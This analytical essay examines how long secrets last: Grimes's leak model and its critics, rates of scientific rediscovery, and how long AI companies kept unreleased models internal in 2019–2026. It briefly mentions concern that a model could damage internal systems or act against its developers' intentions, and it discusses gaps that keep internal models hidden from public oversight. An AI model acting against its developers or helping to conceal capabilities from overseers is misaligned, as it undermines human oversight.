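p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
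| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

In the Tuskegee study, American public health officials observed African American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after it had become the known cure. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound forensic tests before the affair came out in 1998. Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates of the leak rate, about four in a million, to favor the conspirators. He argued that if large plots collapse even at that rate, they collapse at any realistic one.

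The first two rows agree closely only by accident of the headcounts used. The 6,700 is the present-day officer staff of the entire US Public Health Service, because Grimes could not find historical numbers for the small division that ran the study. The 500 is a modern count of FBI forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the microscopic hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Putting 28 into the same formula makes p about one in 230, roughly a thousand times the value Grimes adopted.

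Each estimate also rests on a single event. If a secret with a constant hazard comes out after six years, the 95 percent confidence interval for its yearly hazard runs from 0.4 to 61 percent. So p would be uncertain by a factor of well over a hundred even if Grimes had known exactly who knew each secret.

### What the critics found

In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the journalist Martin Robbins (2017) called the headcounts guesswork and complained, as Hagen did later, that the sample leaves out secrets that are still being kept. He also objected to the cases Grimes included. All three are American, two come from agencies where talking can end a career or have worse consequences, and none involves a group as small as ten or 20.

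Hagen reports another objection, from the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the three men who exposed these scandals was a conspirator. Whitehurst uncovered fraud in which he had taken no part, Buxtun was a health official who came across the study through his job, and Snowden presented himself as an outsider who had discovered the programme. Hagen thinks Grimes could answer that all three at least worked for the institution concerned. But then the number that matters is how many employees were in a position to find out, which Hagen considers too vague to measure. For someone planning to hide a technical lead, this means that N should also include colleagues outside the project who could discover it.

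*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment by a reader of the journal, pointed out the error in the treatment of dying conspirators three days after Grimes's paper appeared. Grimes acknowledged the error within hours and correctly said that it did not affect his main results, which assumed a constant number of conspirators. The correction did change his figures for one-off events. He had estimated that the risk of exposure passes 5 percent at around 650 people, and he replaced this with about 1,328 people over ten years. Robbins still objected that, without the faulty part, the paper consisted of a textbook probability curve and a value of p taken from three cases, one of which gave a value more than 50 times higher than the other two. The evidence supports his criticism of p.

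### Bletchley and a group of fifty

About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, and they kept its work secret for about 30 years. With p at 4.09 in a million per person per year, pNt is 1.23 and the predicted chance of exposure is about 70 percent. The formula therefore gives about a 30 percent chance that they would keep the secret that long, so their silence is less surprising than it looks. With the value of p from the FBI case, exposure would have been almost certain within five years.

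The Bletchley record also puts an upper limit on p, the chance that a given insider exposes the secret in a given year. If 10,000 insiders went 30 years without a decisive leak, that is 300,000 person-years, and p is probably below three divided by that number, or one in 100,000. But many of the 10,000 never saw a decrypt. If only 1,000 knew the central fact, the limit rises to one in 10,000, and the predicted chance of exposure over the 30 years at Grimes's rate falls to 12 percent.

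The formula gives very small values of L for small groups. Fifty people who keep a secret for two years accumulate 100 person-years, so L is 0.04 percent. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the philosopher Ryan Ross calculated that a conspiracy of 100 people would have about a 4 percent chance of exposure after a century and a 95 percent chance after about 7,327 years. He concluded that the argument that somebody would have talked has no force against a plot that needs only a few people.

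Rediscovery is a much larger risk than a leak. Outsiders who were trying to match the work took a median of 4.1 years, which under a constant hazard implies a risk of about 17 percent a year and 29 percent over two years. The two-year figure is about 700 times the leak risk for the group of 50. Doubling the group to 100 people would raise the leak risk to 0.08 percent, which is too small a change to affect planning. Even at the FBI rate, which is 60 times higher, the leak risk for the group of 50 is 2.4 percent.

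This conclusion holds only if p is small. If p were one in 230, the rate that follows from the 28 hair analysts, the same 50 people would have about a one in three chance of exposure in two years, slightly more than the risk from rediscovery. There is no evidence of so high a rate in a well-screened group, and it seems less likely given that ten members of IBM's team kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for 16 years. Still, the claim that leaks hardly matter for small groups depends on p, which nobody has measured for such groups.

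### Where the model breaks down

The formula's worst omission is spying. It treats leaks as accidents that happen to insiders at random, but foreign intelligence services target the people who know the most valuable things. Soviet intelligence had sources at Bletchley, Los Alamos and Arlington Hall at various times in the 1940s. Under Grimes's rate, even a fully staffed Bletchley had only a 12 percent chance of any exposure in its first three years, yet Cairncross was telling Moscow about the codebreaking by 1943. The value of p therefore rises with the importance of the secret, so a small group with a very important secret cannot rely on its size to protect it.

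People also have to believe a leak. Hagen cites apparent confessions to famous assassinations that changed no official account, and notes that such statements are often hard to weigh. The Polish and French books that told the Enigma story before 1974 also drew little attention. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk that any single indiscretion will reveal a secret to the public, though a rival's intelligence service reads more carefully than the public does.

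The ceiling on the model's hazard also distorts its results for very large groups. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the model to supposed plots by drug companies with 886,640 employees between them, and finds an even chance of exposure after 11 weeks. That calculation counts time in weeks. Grimes's original formula, which counts in years, gives 37 weeks for the same people and leak rate, because the hazard cannot exceed one per unit of time, whatever the unit. The simpler form with pNt has no such ceiling and gives ten weeks. For groups of 50 the difference is negligible.

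Grimes also answered the objection that secret projects are compartmentalised. He argued that a scientific fraud cannot be confined to a few people, because other scientists test the claim for themselves and all of them would have to join the plot. This is a good argument about fraud, but a group hiding a real discovery is at a disadvantage because other scientists can make the same discovery without any help. Grimes left exposure by outsiders out of both models and acknowledged that including it would make failure more likely.

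Whether prison sentences or large rewards lower p is currently a matter of opinion. Ross knew of no study that measured how well strong incentives keep conspirators quiet, and thought such a study would be infeasible.

### How often outsiders find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Merton (1963) pointed out that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly drawn attention to such coincidences over 150 years, so the pattern had itself been discovered independently several times.

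The American sociologist Robert Merton took the argument furthest, proposing in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is what needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Cavendish's findings were unknown to others, who made the same discoveries again.

A list of coincidences doesn't show how often rediscovery happens. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies from which a rate could be calculated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63 percent had been beaten to a result at least once, and 1.2 percent had already been beaten on their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the rate is about 2.5 percent per project. The rate for American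 patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the Patent Office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about 0.02 percent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years.

The best data come from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers must deposit a solved structure in a shared database before they publish, and the database keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. Rivals can therefore finish the same work in that time without knowing of each other. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. A team's chance of being scooped between submission and publication was 3 percent.

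How long a secret would last at this rate depends on the period the rate covers. Clancy reasoned that if a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3 percent risk of being scooped, an abandoned idea would have a 54 to 67 percent chance of still being unpublished 20 years later, a half-life of 23 to 34 years. But the 3 percent that Hill and Stein measured applies to a wait of a few months, which is equivalent to 6 to 17 percent a year and a half-life of four to 11 years. The true half-life for an average scientific idea is probably between these two ranges, since the risk is highest while a field is crowding around a problem.

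Important ideas attract more competitors. According to Clancy, the group of similar proteins with the most deposits in the database has almost 50 times as many as the median group. He suggests that the chance of someone else finding a major idea might be 10 percent a year, which leaves only a 12 percent chance that nobody finds it in 20 years. Technical leads worth hiding are major ideas. BUSBY's flaws became public at a rate of 13.5 percent a year, and the historical cases with competitors imply 17 percent, both fairly close to his guess. Clancy makes an exception for discoveries whose value becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for those, so a secret one could stay hidden for decades, as Cocks's method might have if nobody else had needed cheap encryption.

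Separation between research communities also protects a lead. During the First World War, scientists on each side lost access to the other's journals, and Clancy describes a study that found the titles of their papers grew less alike with every year of the war. Soviet and American mathematics also drifted apart during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help before a Soviet colleague told him how much work had been done on such problems in the Soviet Union. Rivals who cannot read each other's work may stop asking the same questions, which would make rediscovery less likely on both sides.

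People who hold an unpublished result are poor judges of the risk that someone else will reach it. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, the average respondent put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, nine times the real figure. Groves, by contrast, underestimated the risk that the Soviets would soon build a bomb. The biologists knew that many similar laboratories were at work, while Groves had little information about the Soviet Union and did not respect it.

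Fear of rediscovery also leads owners to publish sooner, at least where being first brings a reward. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), scientists in the most competitive protein races deposited their results two months sooner than those working on less sought-after proteins, and did worse work. Bell Labs fits this pattern, but the intelligence agencies do not. Two of the factors in the table, competition and a motive to announce, therefore partly measure the same thing.

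### Dropping one case at a time

If removing a single case changes the ranking of the factors, the ranking reflects that case rather than a general pattern. For matching and publicity, the factors can be ranked by the ratio of the longer median to the shorter. For awareness, several medians drop to zero when a case is removed, so the ranking uses the difference in years instead. Large plant is excluded because it has only two cases.

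For publicity, a gain from announcing is the strongest predictor, with a ratio of 20, compared with 12 to 13 for visibility in use and legal penalties. It still ranks first alone in ten of the 12 trials that each leave out one dated case. Leaving out the atomic bomb ties it with legal penalties, and leaving out EternalBlue ties it with visibility in use. For awareness, gain from announcing and visibility in use are the top two predictors in all 11 trials, though their order varies.

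The result for matching is less secure. The factor "outsiders trying" has the highest ratio, 3.9, and no other factor exceeds 2.1. It stays first in 11 of 12 trials, but without stealth aircraft its ratio drops to 2.7, below the 3.5 for "gain from announcing". Only three cases lacked competitors, so each makes up a third of the comparison group. "Outsiders trying" also loses first place on a different measure, the share of pairs in which the case with the factor ended sooner, when either Colossus or differential cryptanalysis is left out. The studies of simultaneous discovery are stronger evidence than these 13 cases that competition matters most to how soon rivals catch up.

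Removing a whole group of cases weakens the findings more. Without the eight that involve GCHQ, the NSA or their predecessors, only five remain: the bomb, stealth aircraft, the transistor, the diamond and the Medallion fund. All five are visible in use, and the only one whose owner had nothing to gain from an announcement has no public date. These cases therefore can't be used to compare visible capabilities with invisible ones, or owners who wanted to announce with owners who did not. Both comparisons depend entirely on the difference between codebreaking agencies and everyone else.

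## How long AI companies have kept new models to themselves, 2019 to 2026

The codebreaking agencies could hide a capability for as long as it worked, but an AI company usually hides a model only for a while, because it has to let customers use the model to earn money from it. In the meantime its own staff can use the model, which is called internal deployment. The record for each model has up to four dates: when the company had it working, when word leaked, when the company announced it, and when the general public could use it. The first date is the least certain, because only the company knows it.

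### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, announced its language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It withheld the largest version until November 5 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. In August, about six months after the announcement, two Brown University students published their own copy of about the same size.

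OpenAI was quieter about GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022, according to its technical report, and spent the next seven months testing it and training it to refuse harmful requests, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Bill Gates later wrote that in September 2022 he had watched the model correctly answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from a biology exam. In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without naming the model. People outside the company used it unknowingly for five weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14 and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running it.

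Rivals took about a year to catch up with GPT-4 after its release. The first models to score about level with the original version were Google's Gemini Ultra, released in February 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released that March. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training, OpenAI's lead lasted about a year and a half.

OpenAI's next large advance, the reasoning model, leaked almost ten months before its release. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it by rewarding correct results. On November 22, 2023, Reuters reported that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems and that some researchers had warned the board about it. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a preview of o1, on September 12, 2024.

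Outsiders therefore knew of the project almost ten months before they could use the result, but they learned only its rough goal from the reports, not its method. After the release, OpenAI continued to protect the method by hiding o1's intermediate steps from users, which it acknowledged was partly to keep its competitive advantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek still matched o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming by January 20, 2025, about four months after the release. DeepSeek also published its training method and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computers could run it.

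### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has given unusually exact dates for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, records that early signs in training pointed to a very capable model. The company worried that the model might damage internal computer systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and staff got access on February 24, 2026.

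On the same day, Anthropic published a Risk Report, one of its regular assessments of the dangers its models pose. The report did not mention Mythos. The company's rules require these reports to cover all its public models and any internal models it determines could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic may not have made that determination about Mythos by February 24, though it had already considered the model risky enough for a special review. In April it rated the risk of Mythos acting against its developers' intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

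Mythos stayed hidden from the public for another 30 days. Anthropic published its blog with software that gave every uploaded file a public web address unless somebody changed the setting, so nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who searched for them. According to Nolan (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge separately found the files. Most were unused images and logos, but one was about a private retreat for European chief executives, and another was a draft blog post about Mythos.

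The draft described a model that was larger and more capable than any Claude model then on sale, expensive to run, and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". *Fortune* told Anthropic about the files on March 26. The company closed the data store, blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

The leak did Anthropic little commercial harm, since the draft already had headings and a publication date and the company announced the model 12 days later. But rivals learned that a larger model had brought a large gain, so spending money on one of their own became less risky. Governments had similarly learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work. For anyone planning to hide a model, the practical lesson is that it can be exposed even if no employee decides to talk and no spy breaks in.

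On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos but offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. Anthropic wrote that the model's gains over earlier models were above the previous trend. It attributed the gains to causes other than AI speeding up its research, but was less confident in its overall judgement about whether AI was doing so than it had been for any earlier model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at discovering them.

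The public got access to a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for 105 days. Mythos's jump in hacking ability equaled about seven months of ordinary progress, roughly twice the length of that head start.

### Model 2 and Astra

Anthropic's next disclosure, in its Risk Report of August 14, was an internal "Model 2" that it did not intend to sell. The model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Staff used both models heavily for programming, long autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't plan to release. It also described the improvement as smaller than the one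 Mythos had brought.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the 186-page document, which covered events up to July 15. Model 2 had therefore existed for at least 30 days before the public heard of it. The size of Anthropic's private lead depends on the measure. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on a general index of abilities, which Mowshowitz estimated to be about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5.

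Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work without giving it every general skill. He also lists reasons a company might hold such a model back, including the danger of misuse and a wish not to help competitors. The second reason would fit the older cases best. But Anthropic does not know exactly how large its lead is, since it reported that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' abilities.

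Outsiders knew OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by name before its release, but only the company's staff could use it. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the launch because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote on September 5 that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had raised productivity so much that his team would ship some products at the company's autumn conference instead of in mid-2027.

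Sottiaux was praising his employer's product in public, and he gave no measurements. Liberty (2026), a pseudonymous writer, quotes him in the newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* and adds some figures that OpenAI had published. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Liberty warns that research was not moving 3.1 times faster, because automating some of the work shifts the bottleneck to the rest. Liberty thinks the important question is whether a private lead grows faster than it spreads to others. If a company uses each unreleased model to build the next one, releasing the old model does not close the gap.

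On September 8, three days after Sottiaux's post and when GPT-6 Astra had only just come out, OpenAI announced a result from a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Customers now had what OpenAI's staff had been using in the summer, but not what some staff were using in September.

### Hundreds of proofs and the Riemann hypothesis

The September result was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About 10,000 copies of the unreleased model had worked on it at once. On October 6 OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, while the journalist Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic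 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results. OpenAI must have held some of them for a time to publish them together, but the accounts of that day do not date the individual proofs.

The most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, was still open. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on one straight line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, and the count of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x times the logarithm of x. Mathematicians had believed this for decades.

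Anthropic had already said publicly that it was trying. In August it asked a Claude model to tackle the hypothesis. The model failed but proved a new result about the distribution of primes along the way, and Anthropic published an account of the work. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, had examined the result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* identified the model as an unreleased research version of Claude and reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

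On Friday, November 20, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it for six weeks with a non-public variant of Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his own timeline, which begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16 with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that includes the original.

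The proof of the broader statement therefore stayed private for four days. Alpöge must have proved the original hypothesis by then too. He may have proved it earlier, but he kept that proof private for less than the 45 days between October 6 and the announcement. Some of that time went into translating the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean version is 17 million lines long, and Claude's explanation in ordinary mathematical language is more than 250,000 pages. Independent mathematicians ran the code through several checking programs and confirmed the proof on November 21, one day after its release.

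Anthropic went public during those four days. Its shares began trading on Thursday, November 19, three days after the date of the generalized proof and one day before the announcement. Investors who bought on the first day did not know that the company's unreleased model had helped settle the best-known problem in mathematics. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the shares, sold at $83, had fallen to $76 by the following Tuesday, even after the announcement, amid wider worries about an AI bubble.

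A human mathematician might have proved the result without any leak. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a separate proof without AI help and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. His draft of more than 900 pages became public a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, and he said it still had problems.

### What forecasters expected a week earlier

Days before the announcement, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was that the twin prime conjecture would be solved in 2035. In July 2026 the forecast was still in the 2040s. An earlier snapshot of 65 forecasters, shown on the page for casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021), gave April 2044, with a one in four chance of a solution by June 2030. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested in October that an AI-assisted proof might come in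 2050.

If the chance is the same every week, a median forecast nine years away implies a chance of about one in 700 in any given week. But Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Professional forecasters are a better test. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put the chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026 at 10 percent, which was much less wrong than the Metaculus forecast.

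Predictions that AI would solve such a problem unaided may still be correct. The median forecast from 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, but Alpöge chose the direction and guided the early work.

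Forecasters were surprised mostly because they read the public evidence too cautiously, and secrecy explains only a small part of the error. The companies hid how strong their newest models were, but the proof did not exist before October 6. By that day forecasters could have known that Anthropic had set a model to work on the hypothesis in August, that OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem in September, and that AI had just settled hundreds of open questions. The CIA made a similar mistake in August 1949. Five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb, the agency named mid-1953 as the most likely date.

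The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and called any figure above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The forecast failed, and Mowshowitz thinks its biggest error was to ignore the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about so short a window without a reason, and the reason can be that the event has already happened. Such a question can therefore be a sign of a hidden advance.

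Within a week of the announcement, the market odds that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction, but that 5 percent had been too low.

### Stronger models behind the public ones

On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep the strongest models internal and sell particular products built on them. Others wanted to stop training new ones.

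Neither company denied in its published reply that it had such models. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. "Far more powerful" is an anonymous, unquantified judgement, and employees worried about safety may choose the most alarming description. The Riemann proof, which came from an unreleased model four days earlier, makes the claim easier to believe.

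If 20 of the sources were insiders and 10,000 people at the two companies knew about the models, then one in 500 spoke to a single reporter, about 500 times the yearly leak rate that Grimes adopted. These insiders were not keeping a wartime secret, as the staff of Bletchley Park were, and they revealed that the models existed but not how to build one. Even so, a company cannot assume that its employees will be as quiet as the Bletchley staff.

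| Model | In use or trained by | First leak | Announcement | General release | Hidden from the public | First working date to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | None known | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | Not established | At least 9 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Rumours only | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | 7 months | 7 months |
| OpenAI's reasoning work | November 2023 | November 22, 2023 | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | Not established | At least 10 months |
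| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) | 30 days | 105 days |
| Model 2 | July 15, 2026 | None known | August 14, 2026 | None planned | At least 30 days | No end date |
| Claude variant behind the Riemann proof | About October 9, 2026 | None known | November 20, 2026 | Not by November 24, 2026 | At least 6 weeks | No end date |

Nearly all the gaps in the table are minimums, because a company may have had a working model for weeks before the first date it mentions. The October 9 date for the variant behind the Riemann proof is simply six weeks before the announcement. That variant may have been the research version that Anthropic described in August, in which case the public had known of it for months without knowing what it could do.

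The table is also right-truncated, since it includes only models that somebody has disclosed. A model that a company trained in 2025, used and never mentioned would be missing. The known gaps seem to have shortened, from seven months or more for the early models to between one and four months in 2026. Fiercer competition may be the reason, but Anthropic also publishes more about its internal models than companies did in 2022, which would make short gaps easier to see.

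### How fast rivals caught up

Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the famous conjecture VP ≠ VNP on November 23, with Anthropic publishing first, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the determinant needs only a modest number of additions and multiplications. The proofs establish that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

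OpenAI probably already had a proof, or nearly had one, and hurried it out when Anthropic published, rather than catching up within hours. Coincidence is less likely, because if each company had been equally likely to publish on any day in a three-month period, independently of the other, the two dates would have matched about one time in 90. ASEA's diamonds likewise came to light after General Electric announced its own. The two AI companies were so close together that each may have been holding a result the other also had.

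Rivals took longer to catch up on the Navier–Stokes problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on it when OpenAI announced its solution on September 8. They announced a stronger one 73 days later, on November 20. They had built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in public over several years, so a rival could start from the same place.

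Buckmaster also raises the possibility of a different kind of leak. According to Scientific American, he alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, would not answer when Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on user data. That data might have included Buckmaster's and Alpöge's private prompts, though nobody has shown that it did. Unlike the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a researcher who uses a competitor's model has to type his unpublished ideas into the competitor's computers.

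Hacking ability took longer to match than proofs did. If Mythos was seven months ahead of trend when Anthropic announced it in April, a rival on the trend would have caught up in about November. OpenAI was already worried about critical hacking abilities in Astra by mid-August, a little over four months after the announcement and less than six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. The two companies ran different tests, so this is only a rough sign that OpenAI had caught up.

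The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have usually trailed the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and, a year later, at about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and it led its class in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot had deliberately weakened its hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent.

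A lag between releases leaves out the time before the first release. If a company uses a model privately for G months and a rival matches it L months after it comes out, the whole lead is

lead = G + L.

The lead lasted about 18 months for GPT-4 (7 before release and 11 after) and at least 14 months for the reasoning models (at least 10 before release and 4 after). If open-weight developers needed three months after June 9 to match Fable 5, Anthropic's lead over them would have been about six and a half months, more than half of it before the public could use the model.

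In this sum, the rival catches up on the day it releases its model, but it may also have used the model privately first. If it did so for two months, the true lead was two months shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold back models, so the gap between their best systems could be much smaller or much larger than the gap between their products, and neither company can measure it from outside.

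## What outsiders can see of an AI project

AI companies can't see inside one another's data centres, but anyone can observe the buildings from outside and follow who joins and leaves a company. Governments can also require companies to file reports, and spies can get more direct evidence. Most of this evidence is better for judging how much a company could do than for learning what it has just done.

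### Buildings, electricity and chips

The computers that train a leading model need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and a company cannot hide construction on that scale from satellites. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst can count the cooling units in a satellite image to estimate a site's power, and from that the number of chips. If the cooling units can remove 300 megawatts of heat, and each chip, with its share of the other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts, the site can support about 200,000 chips.

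Data on the whole industry are also public. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects consumption to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, double that of a year earlier, and data centres supplied about 93 percent of it (Xinhua, November 2026).

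These totals combine all companies and all uses. Outsiders can tie power contracts to particular sites, but the contracts overstate what companies will build. The agency found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that some will never go ahead.

An exact count of a company's chips would not show what they are being used for. The same machines can answer customers' questions, train a new model, or run thousands of copies of an unreleased one on a mathematical problem. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies report what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to unreleased ones. This would help outsiders predict those models' abilities, because a model can often do better with more computing power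 for each answer. Disclosure might also push competitors to move more of their own computers to internal research.

A data centre takes a year or more to plan and build, so most of the visible work comes before any capability jump and shows only that a company hopes for one. If the jump comes from a better training method on existing computers, there is no physical change for outsiders to see. A training run also leaves nothing comparable to the fallout that aircraft could collect after a nuclear test in 1949.

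### Resignations, hiring and silence

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic for three years, resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had given up his shares in the company to leave. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

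A person who gives up money to speak is more believable than an anonymous source. But a resignation can show that an insider is alarmed without showing what any particular model can do, and people resign for many other reasons. Suppose a company loses a prominent researcher in 5 percent of ordinary quarters and in 10 percent of quarters when it is hiding a capability jump. An observer who had put the chance of a hidden jump at 10 percent should raise it to only about 18 percent after such a departure.

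Job advertisements are even weaker evidence. They show which skills a company wants, usually months before the new staff produce anything. They also become less informative as AI systems take over more of the research, because a company can then expand a project without hiring anyone.

Georgy Flerov could infer the American bomb project from the disappearance of fission papers only because physics journals had been full of them. The leading AI companies already publish little about how they train their best models, so one more unpublished method would not stand out. Outsiders also had no reason to notice that Anthropic's February Risk Report left out Mythos, because they didn't know the model existed.

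Press reports have been more useful, such as the early stories about OpenAI's reasoning project. Reporters depend on employees who are willing to talk, and the law protects only some of those employees.

### Who may blow the whistle

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates companies that develop the most advanced AI models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the largest of these companies must give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must update them monthly on the investigation. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is very similar but has no such protection.

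An engineer who trains a model, or a finance employee who notices a sudden change in computing budgets, may well fall outside California's definition. The law also concerns danger, and a model far ahead of its rivals is not in itself a safety incident, so an employee who revealed only its existence might have no protection. Kwon and Casper add that even a protected employee has to recognise a problem, understand that it matters to regulators and accept a risk to their career.

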